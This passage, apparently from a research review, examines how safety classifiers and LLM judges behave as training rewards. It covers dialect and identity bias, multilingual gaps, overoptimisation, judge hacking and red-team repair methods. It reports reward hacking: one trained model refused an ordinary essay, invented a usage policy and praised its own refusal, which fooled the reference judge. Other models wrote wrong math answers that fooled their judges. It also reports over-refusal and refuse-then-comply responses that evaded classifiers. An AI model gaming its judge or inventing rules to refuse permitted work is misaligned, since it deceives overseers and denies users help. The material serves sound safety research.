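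Newer evidence is mixed. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) had GPT-5.4 rewrite 4,616 image-generation prompts in five English dialects. An open text filter from 2022 wrongly flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. The rate was almost unchanged for Indian English and lower for Jamaican English. Typing errors that changed the text by a similar amount had almost no effect on the rate, so the filter was reacting to something more specific than unusual spelling.

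OpenAI's moderation service instead missed most harmful prompts. It caught 30.0% of them in standard English, 26.9% in African American English and 25.4% in Jamaican English. It flagged almost no harmless prompts in any dialect.

No native speakers checked the rewritten prompts, and the study did not test Llama Guard, WildGuard or Qwen3Guard. Reward models, which are closer to alignment training, also show the older bias. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models were on average 4% less accurate at matching human preferences on African American texts, and often scored these texts below their mainstream equivalents.

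The effect on training depends on whether the dialect is in the prompt or the response. Under GRPO, a penalty that falls equally on every response to a prompt cancels out. But if the judge flags helpful answers to dialect speakers and passes refusals, the model will learn to refuse those speakers more often. If the judge penalises dialect in the response, the model will learn to avoid it, even with users who write in it.

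Kim and colleagues found that more varied training data can remove the dialect bias. When a small classifier was trained only on standard English, its false alarm rate differed by an average of 11.5 points between dialects and standard English. Balanced data removed the gap, and even data with 1% dialect text reduced it to about 0.1 points. But the training and test prompts came from the same rewriting process, so real speech would be harder to classify. Real examples are also scarce. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) puts African American Language at between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major pretraining datasets.

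### Words for groups of people

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) measured how often three current classifiers flagged web sentences that mention different groups. It counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as a flag.

| Classifier | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
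| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

The rates are so high because the sample contains only sentences that at least one pretraining filter had already flagged, often for a sexual word. The sentences also differ in content from group to group. If more of those about women came from pornography, a higher rate for women would be partly correct. The comparison shows that the rates are unequal, but it can't show that changing "man" to "woman" in the same sentence would change the verdict.

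Reclaimed slurs are a more direct test, because the same word can be an insult or a sign of belonging. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested systems on 300 social media posts containing one of three slurs, each labelled by at least five members of the community concerned. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use and nearly every derogatory one, so its flags seem to have depended on the word alone. For the slur reclaimed in Black communities, nearly every system agreed with the annotators no better than chance.

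The test was harder for the classifiers than for the annotators. The annotators were told to assume that the author belonged to the group, but a classifier often can't tell this from the post. In addition, WildGuard is built for requests to an assistant, and these posts weren't requests.

Chance and Chang then added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. The definitions helped four of the six systems that could use them and made the other two worse. ShieldGemma's F1 score for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but its estimated probability of a violation also fell for derogatory posts, which increases the risk of missing real abuse. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) proposes checking an exemption for harmless self-identification before any other rule. The judge would still have to recognise harmless self-identification, the task these systems failed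 at.

Classifiers also make the opposite error, missing hostility that contains no obviously hostile words. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited five commercial moderation services and found that they relied heavily on the names of groups. The services too often flagged posts arguing against hate, and they missed coded hate that didn't include those names.

*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models refused to write toxic content about some groups but wrote it about more dominant ones. A judge that reacts to group names could teach a model to do this, although the study did not trace the behaviour to such a judge.

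### Languages other than English

Inan and colleagues trained the original Llama Guard only on English examples and did not guarantee that it would work in other languages. Among newer classifiers, Qwen3Guard is reported to cover 119 languages, and PolyGuard, another open classifier, covers 17. Sabadin and colleagues tested both in eleven languages on short statements that native speakers had written or checked. These included hateful statements without slurs or swearing and harmless ones that resembled hate, for example because they quoted a hateful remark to condemn it.

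| Language | Qwen3Guard-8B: hate missed | Qwen3Guard-8B: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8.6% | 26.2% | 0.7% | 60.7% |
| Spanish | 9.3% | 30.5% | 4.3% | 63.5% |
| Mandarin | 24.3% | 23.0% | 5.7% | 61.2% |
| Arabic | 63.4% | 28.7% | 15.9% | 69.0% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 77.1% | 19.9% | 40.0% | 56.7% |

If Qwen3Guard supplied a yes/no reward for these statements, the average reward in English would be 0.74 for harmless statements and 0.09 for hateful ones. For Hindi in Latin letters, the averages would be 0.80 and 0.77, so a model trained on this reward would learn almost no difference between them. A developer who checked only false alarms would miss this problem, because both classifiers had their lowest false-alarm rate in Hindi.

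A larger classifier still performed poorly in some languages. Replacing the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard with the 8-billion-parameter version raised the average area under the ROC curve from 0.65 to 0.81 in nine of the languages, but only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic. In Hindi it stayed at 0.54, close to guessing.

The exact rates are uncertain because the hateful statements came from only about 20 templates per language and the classifiers were built to judge requests to an assistant. All three researchers also have ties to Tuteliq, which sells harm-detection systems. Even so, the gaps for Arabic and Hindi are much too large for the small number of templates to explain.

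Training data in the language being classified seems to help. *IndicGuard* (2026) reports separate classifiers for English and ten Indian languages, trained partly on examples adapted to local culture. On responses, the English classifier had an F1 score of 0.85 and the others scored between 0.81 and 0.84. These overall scores don't show whether the classifiers would catch the coded hate that Qwen3Guard missed.

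### Who decides what counts as harm

Some disagreements with a classifier are disagreements with its content policy. Llama Guard 3's main categories come from MLCommons, whose working group included people from industry, universities, policy and civil society. MD-Judge uses the 66 categories of a research benchmark, and Alibaba's Qwen Team chose the categories for Qwen3Guard.

Stranisci and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard on 257,210 web sentences that pretraining filters had let through. Intellectual property and privacy made up 69% of Llama Guard 3's unsafe verdicts, while representation and toxicity made up 75% of MD-Judge's. "Politically sensitive" topics made up 23% of Qwen3Guard's.

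Individual sentences show what these choices mean in practice:

- *Medicine.* A sentence explained how people scrape a wart to examine the blood clots inside. Llama Guard 3 and MD-Judge passed it, and Qwen3Guard called it controversial under "unethical acts".
- *Sex work.* All three classifiers flagged an advertisement for escorts. One annotator wanted to keep it because removing such text would make sex workers less visible, while annotators marked similar advertisements for removal as degrading.
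- *Politics.* All three flagged a sentence accusing the Democratic Party of using asylum to bring in foreign voters. An annotator objected that removing it would lose a political point of view, though a rule against hostility to immigrants might reasonably cover it.

The two annotators, both linguistics students, would have kept 91.3% of the flagged sentences in a sample of 500. They were deciding whether to remove text from training data, not whether a chatbot should say it. Still, their answers show how much material a developer might lose by using a classifier's policy for a purpose it was not written for.

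In alignment training, the classifier's harm categories affect which topics the model will discuss. Suppose a user asks whether an epilepsy drug makes emergency contraception less reliable. A reward based on Llama Guard 4's rule against specialized advice would favour referring the user to a doctor without answering, whereas a judge without that rule would have no basis for penalising a correct answer.

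The best argument for a fixed policy is that identical answers get the same treatment whoever is on shift, and researchers can compare one training run with another. A published policy also lets outsiders check whether a classifier follows it. Llama Guard 3's hate category covers content that "demeans or dehumanizes" people, and Chance and Chang point out that this definition should exclude reclaimed slurs. When the classifier flags them anyway, critics can call this an error under Meta's own rules.

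One objection to a single policy is that it can consistently apply one group's judgement to everyone. Stranisci and colleagues want developers to consult the people whose identities the rules affect, and to publish how often a filter flags each group. A developer could do both and still keep the policy fixed during a training run. But consultation would improve only the rules, and in the tests of reclaimed slurs the classifier often failed to follow rules that were already reasonable.

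## What optimisation does to the judge's errors

A judge's test score measures its mistakes on existing responses. Training produces new responses and makes the ones that score well more common. Suppose each response to a harmful prompt has a 1% chance of being harmful and still getting past the judge. The chance of at least one such response is about 8% in a group of eight and 63% (1 − 0.99^100) in a group of 100. Each run by Lee and colleagues sampled about 30,700 responses to harmful prompts, so at that rate the judge would reward about 300 harmful ones. Each reward makes similar responses more likely.

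### Accurate on the test, blind after training

Take an invented judge that never raises a false alarm and catches nearly all harm. Training with a yes/no reward removes every response it catches and leaves the others in their original proportions:

| Responses to harmful prompts | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, caught | 6,000 | 0 |
| Harmful, passed | 100 | 250 |
| Harmless, passed | 3,900 | 9,750 |

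Before training, the judge has 99% accuracy and 98% recall. After training, the unchanged judge still has 97.5% accuracy, but its recall is zero because the only harm left is the kind it misses.

Training cut harmful responses from 61% to 2.5%. But harmful responses the judge missed grew two and a half times, even though they never received a higher reward than harmless ones. They would have grown further if they had scored slightly higher than harmless responses.

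In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove that a sufficiently low test error guarantees a good result after training. But a reward model whose test error is low, though not that low, can still produce a bad model, mainly because training changes which responses the reward model has to score.

### The overoptimisation curve

The standard measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to provide the labels instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, and optimised language models against those smaller models. They could then compare the score being optimised with the "true" score from the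 large model.

The true score rose at first and then fell, while the optimised score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fitted the true score:

best-of-N sampling: true score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: true score = d × (α − β × log d)

α describes the early gain and β how quickly errors reduce it (this β is not the KL penalty). With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, best-of-N sampling peaks at a true score of 1 when d = 2, which takes about 150 samples per prompt. With 22,000 samples, d is 3 and the true score falls to 0.75. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

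Larger reward models and more reward-model training data raised the peak true score. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. When the model being trained was larger, it gained less from optimisation, but its true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty had the same effect on the true score as stopping early and did not improve the score at any given KL divergence from the starting model, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

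Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, provide one, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence allowed:

achievable gain ≈ constant × √(the smaller of log M and K)

M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, so they can at most identify the best of 2M. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 2,000 responses is at most about 3.9 standard deviations above average, and the best of 2 million at most about 5.4. A thousand times more data therefore raises this limit by less than 40%. Moving further from the starting model than log M justifies brings no more real improvement and risks exploiting the judge's errors.

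The formula fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons very well. Safety classifiers learn from labels instead of comparisons, so the exact formula may not apply to them, but extra data probably has a similarly slow effect.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) found the same decline in methods such as DPO, which learn directly from preferences without reinforcement learning. The decline often began before the model had finished its first pass through the data.

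### Judges with the same test score

A test score can also be a poor guide to which judge to use. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to imitate the quality scores of gpt-oss-120b, then used the judges' scores as rewards. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before scoring, and others scored immediately. The researchers measured each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a scale where 100 is perfect.

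| Judge used as the reward | Agreement on a fixed test | gpt-oss-120b's score for the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| The same, with written criteria | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4 billion parameters, reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8 billion parameters, reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The smallest judge in the table had the lowest agreement but seemed to give much better results than the 14-billion-parameter judges. Among judges that didn't reason, larger ones only delayed the decline, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it.

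The researchers then read the responses and found that a Llama model trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had refused a request for a 350-word essay on habits for success, invented a usage policy that banned such essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. It used this strategy consistently in more than 100 examples they inspected. gpt-oss-120b kept giving it high marks even after the researchers rewrote the instructions to warn against the trick. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the Llama model scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5. So the reasoning judges hadn't prevented reward hacking, and the trick the model learned also worked on the judge meant to detect it.

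### Judge hacking on mathematics problems

Mathematics gives a cleaner test because a program can check the final answer. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen models on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems. The judge saw each problem and solution but not the correct answer, and the reward was its calibrated probability that the solution was right. There was no KL penalty. These are the results for the 0.5-billion-parameter model after 150 steps:

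| Judge | Test answers accepted | Test answers correct | Wrong training answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% | 43% → 99% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 45% → 99% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 27% → 86% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 16% → 47% |

In one accepted answer, the model correctly works out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then adds these up to 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge scored this answer 0.82. Most of the answers that fooled the judges were fluent solutions like this one, not strange strings of text.

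Wang also trained both models with the correct answers as the reward. The 1.5-billion-parameter model then gained 5.4 percentage points on new problems, so the judges caused its earlier failure to improve. The smaller model had no detectable gain even with correct answers, which makes its flat result with the 7-billion-parameter judge less informative. Its collapse to 2% is still informative, because nothing similar happened when the correct answers were the reward.

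Judges that were better at separating right from wrong answers at the start were fooled less, with a rank correlation of −0.69 across 12 pairs of judge and model. Judge size alone predicted this less well. Among judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families, training turned between 37% and 85% of the initially rejected wrong answers into accepted ones.

In one comparison Wang planned in advance, the judge was fooled 3.5 times sooner in the pair with the larger gap in ability between the judge and the trained model. The common view that hacking depends on this gap predicts the opposite, but the study's twelve pairs are too few to settle the question.

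For harm too, a rising acceptance rate is not evidence of improvement, and a judge that starts out more accurate is probably harder to fool. The rates themselves don't transfer to harm, because the model has different options. A weak model that can't solve a problem has no honest way to earn the reward, so its easiest option is to persuade the judge. Under a safety-only reward, a model asked for something harmful can always refuse, which is easy and scores well, so the pressure to hide harm should be weaker. The pressure could be stronger under a reward that penalises refusal, such as the Qwen Team's hybrid, because safe and useful answers to harmful requests are harder to write than refusals.

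Harm also lacks an answer key. Wang could show that 31 was wrong, but people often disagree about whether a response is harmful.

### The share and the amount of missed harm

Lee and colleagues' study of Jev focused on harmful responses that the judge confidently rates as safe. They defined confidence as the larger of p and 1 − p, where p is Jev's estimated probability that a response is harmful. They set the threshold at 0.93, the lowest value at which Jev's confident verdicts were at least 95% accurate on 100 calibration items. A *confident miss* is therefore a harmful response to which Jev gives less than about a 7% chance of harm. A system that sends only uncertain cases to a stronger judge never rechecks these responses.

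They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with two runs for each combination of model and reward. The 12,000 training prompts were a mixture of harmful, borderline and ordinary requests. They compared six rewards for harmful prompts:

- *Probability:* the probability reward, with Jev as the judge.
- *Probability with helpfulness:* the same, with a helpfulness score added to the reward on the other prompts.
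- *Yes/no:* the yes/no reward, also with Jev as the judge (Llama only).
- *Escalation:* Jev's probability when it is confident, and a yes/no verdict from gpt-4o-mini when it isn't.
- *General model:* a yes/no verdict from gpt-4o-mini on every response.
- *WildGuard:* the probability reward, with WildGuard as the judge (Llama only).

Two reference judges, Qwen3Guard-8B and gpt-oss-120b, scored the training responses for measurement only. Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label counted as safe. The researchers then calculated two figures:

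share = confident misses / all harmful responses

amount = confident misses / all responses to harmful prompts

The share of harmful responses that a judge misses and the number it misses can move in opposite directions. In the main Llama run with the probability reward, 10,000 responses to harmful prompts early in training would include about 1,030 harmful ones, of which Jev confidently passed 148. Late in training there would be about 300, of which it passed 54. The missed responses rose from 14% to 18% of harmful responses but fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of all responses. Training reduced the harmful responses Jev missed, but more slowly than the ones it caught.

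The table gives the amount for Llama in percent, comparing the first 50 steps with steps 150 to 299 in each run.

| Reward | Qwen3Guard, run 1 | Qwen3Guard, run 2 | gpt-oss, run 1 | gpt-oss, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1.48 → 0.54 | 1.74 → 1.30 | 0.70 → 0.44 | 1.12 → 0.72 |
| Probability with helpfulness | 1.25 → 0.47 | 1.43 → 0.47 | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.84 → 0.45 |
| Yes/no | 2.41 → 3.93 | 2.00 → 3.74 | 1.42 → 1.98 | 1.49 → 2.16 |
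| Escalation | 1.58 → 2.59 | 1.65 → 2.27 | 1.03 → 1.11 | 0.92 → 1.19 |
| General model | 1.67 → 2.71 | 2.17 → 2.60 | 1.03 → 1.17 | 1.41 → 1.29 |
| WildGuard | 0.27 → 0.21 | 0.16 → 0.21 | 0.95 → 2.01 | 1.18 → 1.54 |

Eleven runs used Jev's probability reward, with or without helpfulness, including the Qwen runs and three Llama runs with other training settings. The amount fell in all 11 when measured by Qwen3Guard, with statistical significance in seven, and in 10 when measured by gpt-oss.

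The yes/no reward used the same judge, and the amount rose significantly in both runs. In the second run, the overall rate of harmful responses fell from 19.5% to 12.4%, so a developer who watched only that rate would have missed this rise. A later breakdown by topic showed a significant rise only on medical prompts (5.2 points) and mental-health prompts (6.7 points). This topic result is tentative because gpt-oss's judgments showed no significant change on those prompts.

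The form of the reward probably matters because Jev often assigns a slightly raised probability of harm to harmful responses that it passes. The yes/no reward discards this signal, while the probability reward keeps it and GRPO magnifies it.

Under the yes/no reward, all eight rewards were also identical in 92% of the harmful-prompt groups, which left the model nothing to learn from in those groups. Under the probability reward, the figure was 70% to 75%. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found a similar advantage for finer scores on medical and scientific questions. Ratings from 0 to 10 produced fewer ties than true/false verdicts and led to a better model after training in 10 of 16 comparisons.

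The WildGuard results show the risk of relying on one reference judge. Passed harm barely changed when measured with Qwen3Guard, but when measured with gpt-oss it rose in both runs, significantly in one. Most of the responses behind this rise opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for, like the locked-shed answer. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such responses from late in training as unsafe. Nobody checked these responses by hand, so they suggest a problem in one run but don't prove that the model learned to exploit WildGuard.

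### Benchmarks and over-refusal

Lee and colleagues also tested the final models. The table gives percentages for the two Llama runs with each reward. OR-Bench-Hard is a set of 1,319 harmless prompts that look harmful. The win rate compares the general quality of each model's answers with those of the original model.

| Reward | HarmBench attack success | OR-Bench-Hard refusals | Win rate against original |
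|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 28.7 | 28.7 | 50 |
| Probability | 4.0 / 15.3 | 25.6 / 15.7 | 22.7 / 34.1 |
| Probability with helpfulness | 1.7 / 3.3 | 42.8 / 22.9 | 59.4 / 53.2 |
| Yes/no | 16.3 / 16.7 | 9.0 / 24.0 | 27.5 / 33.9 |
| Escalation | 2.3 / 9.7 | 49.7 / 39.3 | 17.0 / 26.2 |
| General model | 6.0 / 7.7 | 29.7 / 31.5 | 25.3 / 33.1 |
| WildGuard | 4.0 / 6.3 | 59.1 / 19.6 | 40.3 / 45.2 |

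Every reward made Llama look safer on HarmBench, even the yes/no reward, which increased the harmful answers that the judge confidently passed. The probability reward made Llama's answers clearly worse in general, but adding helpfulness to the reward more than reversed that decline.

Over-refusal was much less predictable. With the helpfulness term, one Llama run refused 42.8% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts and the other refused 22.9%. Qwen did worse, with refusals rising from 17.9% to 47.8% and 76.9% in its two runs under the plain probability reward, and to 70.2% and 26.6% with the helpfulness term. Because there were only two runs per reward, small differences in the table mean little.

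A cruder reward can teach refusal even more directly. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One reward depended only on the form of the response and strongly favoured refusal. A larger model, used as the reference, classified 42.6% of the smallest model's responses as reward hacking, and 48.1% when the inputs were ambiguous. The rate was higher still among responses whose reward had risen during training, which suggests that training was creating new failures.

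Increasing scale to 32 billion parameters lowered the hacking rate on clear inputs to 18.3%, but 54.9% of responses were still worse than before reinforcement learning. Adding a check against reference answers lowered the hacking rate at that size to 11.9%. These rewards were simple rules, so a good safety classifier would probably do better.

### What people made of the missed harm

Reference judges also make mistakes, so Lee and colleagues had two people label 200 responses from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs. Both runs used the probability reward and a stronger KL penalty.

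Sixty of these were responses that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had labelled unsafe or controversial. The final human label was "harmful" for eight of them, or 13.3% (95% interval 5.0% to 23.3%). Qwen3Guard had labelled 18 of the sixty unsafe, the only label that counted as harmful in the measurements, and people agreed with that label for two. Qwen3Guard, the reference judge, therefore seems to overstate how many harmful responses Jev confidently passed by a factor of seven to nine.

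The human labels were also an uncertain standard, because the two annotators agreed little (Cohen's kappa of 0.21, where 0 is chance agreement). The final label followed one designated annotator, and the two never agreed that a confident miss was harmful. If a harmful label from either annotator had been enough, the figure for the 60 responses would have been 33.3% instead of 13.3%. Reasonable people may disagree about much of what Jev misses.

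The audit is most useful for estimating the level of passed harm at the end of those two runs. It can't confirm that this level fell, because it includes no responses from early in training. It also includes no responses from the yes/no or WildGuard runs, so the two most worrying results in the study depend entirely on automated judges.

### Do other judges miss the same responses?

Before training, Lee and colleagues tested Jev on 267 responses from WildGuard's test set that people had labelled harmful. Jev confidently passed 30 of them and made no confident false alarms. For a fair comparison, they set the other classifiers' thresholds so that each was uncertain about the same share of responses as Jev, 19.4%. Llama Guard 3 then confidently passed 29 of the 267 harmful responses.

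If the two judges' mistakes were independent, Llama Guard 3 would miss the same fraction of Jev's 30 misses as of all harmful responses:

expected overlap = 30 × 29/267 ≈ 3.3

The actual overlap was 15. An overlap that large would happen by chance less than one time in a million. WildGuard shared 16 of Jev's misses, compared with about four if their misses were independent.

So if Llama Guard 3 were added as a second check, both judges would still confidently pass 15 of the 267 harmful responses, not three. That would still halve Jev's confident misses, though Llama Guard 3 could add false alarms. Some of the 15 may be harmless responses that humans mislabelled as harmful, which would make the judges' errors look more similar than they are.

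The weakness also remained after an update. A new version of Jev confidently missed 29 of the 267. Rechecking all 4,324 test items cost 14 cents, so a developer can easily afford to repeat the check with every release.

### Adding a second judge

Adding a second judge to the reward makes some errors harder to exploit, and Aouad and colleagues cite work in which groups of reward models reduced overoptimisation. The overlap figures suggest that the benefit is limited when judging harm, and *Coin Flip* found that averaging judges didn't fix their shared errors.

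The second judge is probably more useful as a reference judge, kept out of the reward. The only sign of a problem with WildGuard came from gpt-oss, and testing Self-RedTeam with other judges ruled out some errors specific to its training judge. But a reference judge can still be fooled by a trick that it did not help reward, as the invented usage policies showed.

### Escalating to a stronger judge

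Sending only uncertain cases to an expensive judge saves money and often improves accuracy. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, trained a fast reward model to compare pairs of responses and estimate how unfamiliar each pair was. It sent the unfamiliar pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. These are its accuracies on the RewardBench test, in percent:

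| Pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | All categories | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3 | 90.0 | 89.4 |
| 42.5%, the most uncertain | 91.6 | 97.0 | 90.0 |
| 42.5%, chosen at random | 89.1 | 91.9 | 91.6 |
| All | 92.3 | 96.9 | 91.1 |

Sending the pairs the fast model was unsure about to DeepSeek-R1 helped a lot with reasoning but hardly at all with safety, where sending random pairs worked slightly better. DeepSeek-R1 was only 1.7 points better than the fast model on safety, so there was little to gain. The result also suggests that the fast model's safety mistakes weren't concentrated in the pairs it was unsure about. In training, sending 18% of pairs to the stronger judge raised the Arena-Hard win rate from 28.1% to 29.8%.

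The Jev audit gives more direct evidence about harm. Of 10 confidently passed responses that people had labelled harmful, gpt-4o-mini caught none, and two much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, caught only one. Ten responses are too few for a reliable rate, but the result gives little reason to expect a stronger judge to find these misses.

Escalation worked better on the 40 audited responses for which Jev had low confidence. gpt-4o-mini caught seven of the nine harmful ones, but it also flagged 18 of the 31 harmless ones, compared with eight for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those false alarms may explain why the Llama models trained with escalation refused so many harmless prompts. Raising the confidence threshold to 0.99 would escalate more cases and cut Jev's confident misses from 11.2% of harmful responses to 1.9%. However, the stronger judge would then have to evaluate 63% of all responses,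 and it might still get the difficult ones wrong.

### Retraining the judge

Another option is to find the judge's mistakes and train the judge on them. *ARES*, an Amazon project by Liang, Ma and colleagues, does this for a reward model before using it to train a language model.

A language model called the Safety Mentor builds attacks from four parts: a harmful topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic. In one example, a digital forensics expert asks for instructions for making a deepfake, supposedly as a courtroom demonstration. The Mentor also writes a harmful answer and a safe one, and the reward model scores both. The model being trained writes its own answer, which a separate judge grades from 0 (safe) to 5. Later attacks are more likely to use combinations that have exposed failures.

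If the reward model gives a high score to harmful text, the researchers add the example to its training data. If the trained model writes something harmful, they add the prompt to the reinforcement learning set. They repair the reward model first because it would otherwise keep rewarding the same mistakes. Both stages also use ordinary helpfulness data and examples that discourage over-refusal.

The test used Qwen3-1.7B. The third column gives results for the same two-stage repair with a general safety dataset instead of targeted attacks. All figures are percentages.

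| Test | Original model | After ordinary RLHF | Repair with general data | ARES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, safe responses | 66 | 75 | 88 | 95 |
| StrongREJECT, safe responses | 76 | 79 | 94 | 97 |
| XSTest, harmless prompts refused | 11 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 57 | 48 | 61 | 56 |

Repairing the reward model seems to matter. When the researchers trained only the language model, using 3,000 successful attacks and the original reward model, 86% of HarmBench responses were safe. The full method reached 91% with 2,000 examples.

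The repaired system failed on 4.3% of attempts in a second round of attacks, down from 63.5%. Samvelyan and colleagues found a much higher rate when they repeated their search, although the attacks, models and judges were different. ARES doesn't cover attacks such as GCG.

Both rounds depended on the same kind of automated judge. Three security researchers checked 100 of its verdicts and agreed with every "safe" verdict and 96% of the "unsafe" ones. But the "safe" responses were explicit refusals, so the check provides little evidence of how well the judge detects subtle harm.

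Liang and colleagues argue that there is no circular dependence, because the final reward comes from the repaired reward model, not the judge. But the judge helped select the examples for the repair. If it missed a kind of harm in the trained model's answers, that harm would be less likely to enter the repair data and would also be missing from the 4.3%. Liang and colleagues accept in their limitations section that the judge sets an upper limit on what ARES can achieve.

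ARES also repaired the reward model once and then froze it. Retraining it repeatedly as the language model changed would deal more directly with new errors, but ARES didn't test that.

### Stopping early

If the true score rises and then falls, the simplest remedy is to stop training at the peak. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* describes a stopping rule that provably avoids the decline. Any such guarantee needs an assumption about how far the reward is from the real objective, and developers rarely know that distance when the objective concerns harm.

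In practice, safety doesn't always follow a smooth curve. These are HarmBench attack success rates at three points in some of Lee and colleagues' Llama runs:

| Run | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, run 2 | 3.3% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| Yes/no, run 2 | 18.3% | 7.0% | 16.7% |
| Escalation, run 1 | 51.0% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| General model, run 2 | 73.0% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

Stopping at step 200 would have helped in three of these runs, but stopping at step 100 would have left two models much less safe than the original, which had a rate of 28.7%. No fixed number of steps is safe, so a developer has to test several saved versions of the model and choose among them.

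Deciding when to stop training also requires a measure that training hasn't corrupted. The training judge's reward usually keeps rising after the true score has peaked. In the experiment with reasoning judges, gpt-oss-120b's score also kept rising because the model had learned to deceive it, so a developer relying on that score would have had no reason to stop.

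## How classifier supervision compares with human supervision

The fairest way to compare automated verdicts with human labels is to train two copies of the same model, one on each, and have people rate the results. Measuring agreement with human labels isn't enough, because a judge can score well on a fixed test set and still provide a poor reward signal. Few projects have run this comparison for harm, and the two best known used prompted general models as judges, not safety classifiers.

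### Rules instead of ratings

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, OpenAI, 2024) reports one of these comparisons. It starts with a written policy that assigns each request one of three kinds of response. The model should answer harmless requests, give a short, polite refusal to someone asking, for example, how to commit a crime, and a more sympathetic refusal to someone asking about methods of self-harm.

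The researchers then broke the policy into simple yes/no statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's request". A large language model estimated the probability φ that each statement was true, and the reward added these up with different weights:

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

The helpfulness score comes from an ordinary reward model trained on human preferences. To set the weights, the researchers had a language model write four responses of known quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that calls for refusal, these were one ideal refusal, two clumsy ones and one response with the forbidden content. The fitting procedure looks for weights that put the better response in each pair at least one point ahead:

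loss = max(0, 1 + total reward of worse response − total reward of better response)

Suppose the helpfulness model gives bomb-making instructions a score of 3 and a polite refusal a score of 1, which results in a loss of 3. If "contains disallowed content" gets a weight of −4 and "refuses" a weight of 1, the total becomes −1 for the instructions and 2 for the refusal, and the loss falls to zero. Each kind of response has only about 20 weights, so a laptop can fit them in minutes.

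The safety part of this reward needed 518 human-labelled responses, which the researchers used to tune the grader's prompts. It also needed a very capable grader. The largest model judged 94% of the statements correctly, and the smallest only 44%.

For the human baseline, annotators with months of experience on similar prompts rated four responses to each safety prompt from 1 to 7. They produced roughly 25,000 ratings, nearly fifty times as many labels as the classifier approach used. Researchers on the team then rated the final models' responses without knowing which model had written them. Results are reported as percentages.

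| Safety training | Responses without disallowed content | Harmless requests answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness data only) | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 |
| Human ratings | 100.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 |
| Rule Based Rewards | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 |

This F1 score gives equal weight to the first two columns, instead of combining precision and recall. Even the model with no safety training scores higher than the one trained on human ratings. A developer who considers harmful answers worse than unnecessary refusals would rank the three models differently.

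The first column also makes the differences in safety look small, because it covers all the prompts, and about four fifths of them were harmless. The rule-trained model's 2.7% is nine or ten responses. If they were all answers to the 70 harmful requests, it failed on about 13% of those requests, while the human-trained model failed on none. But the rule-trained model refused about 8 harmless requests, compared with about 40 for the human-trained model.

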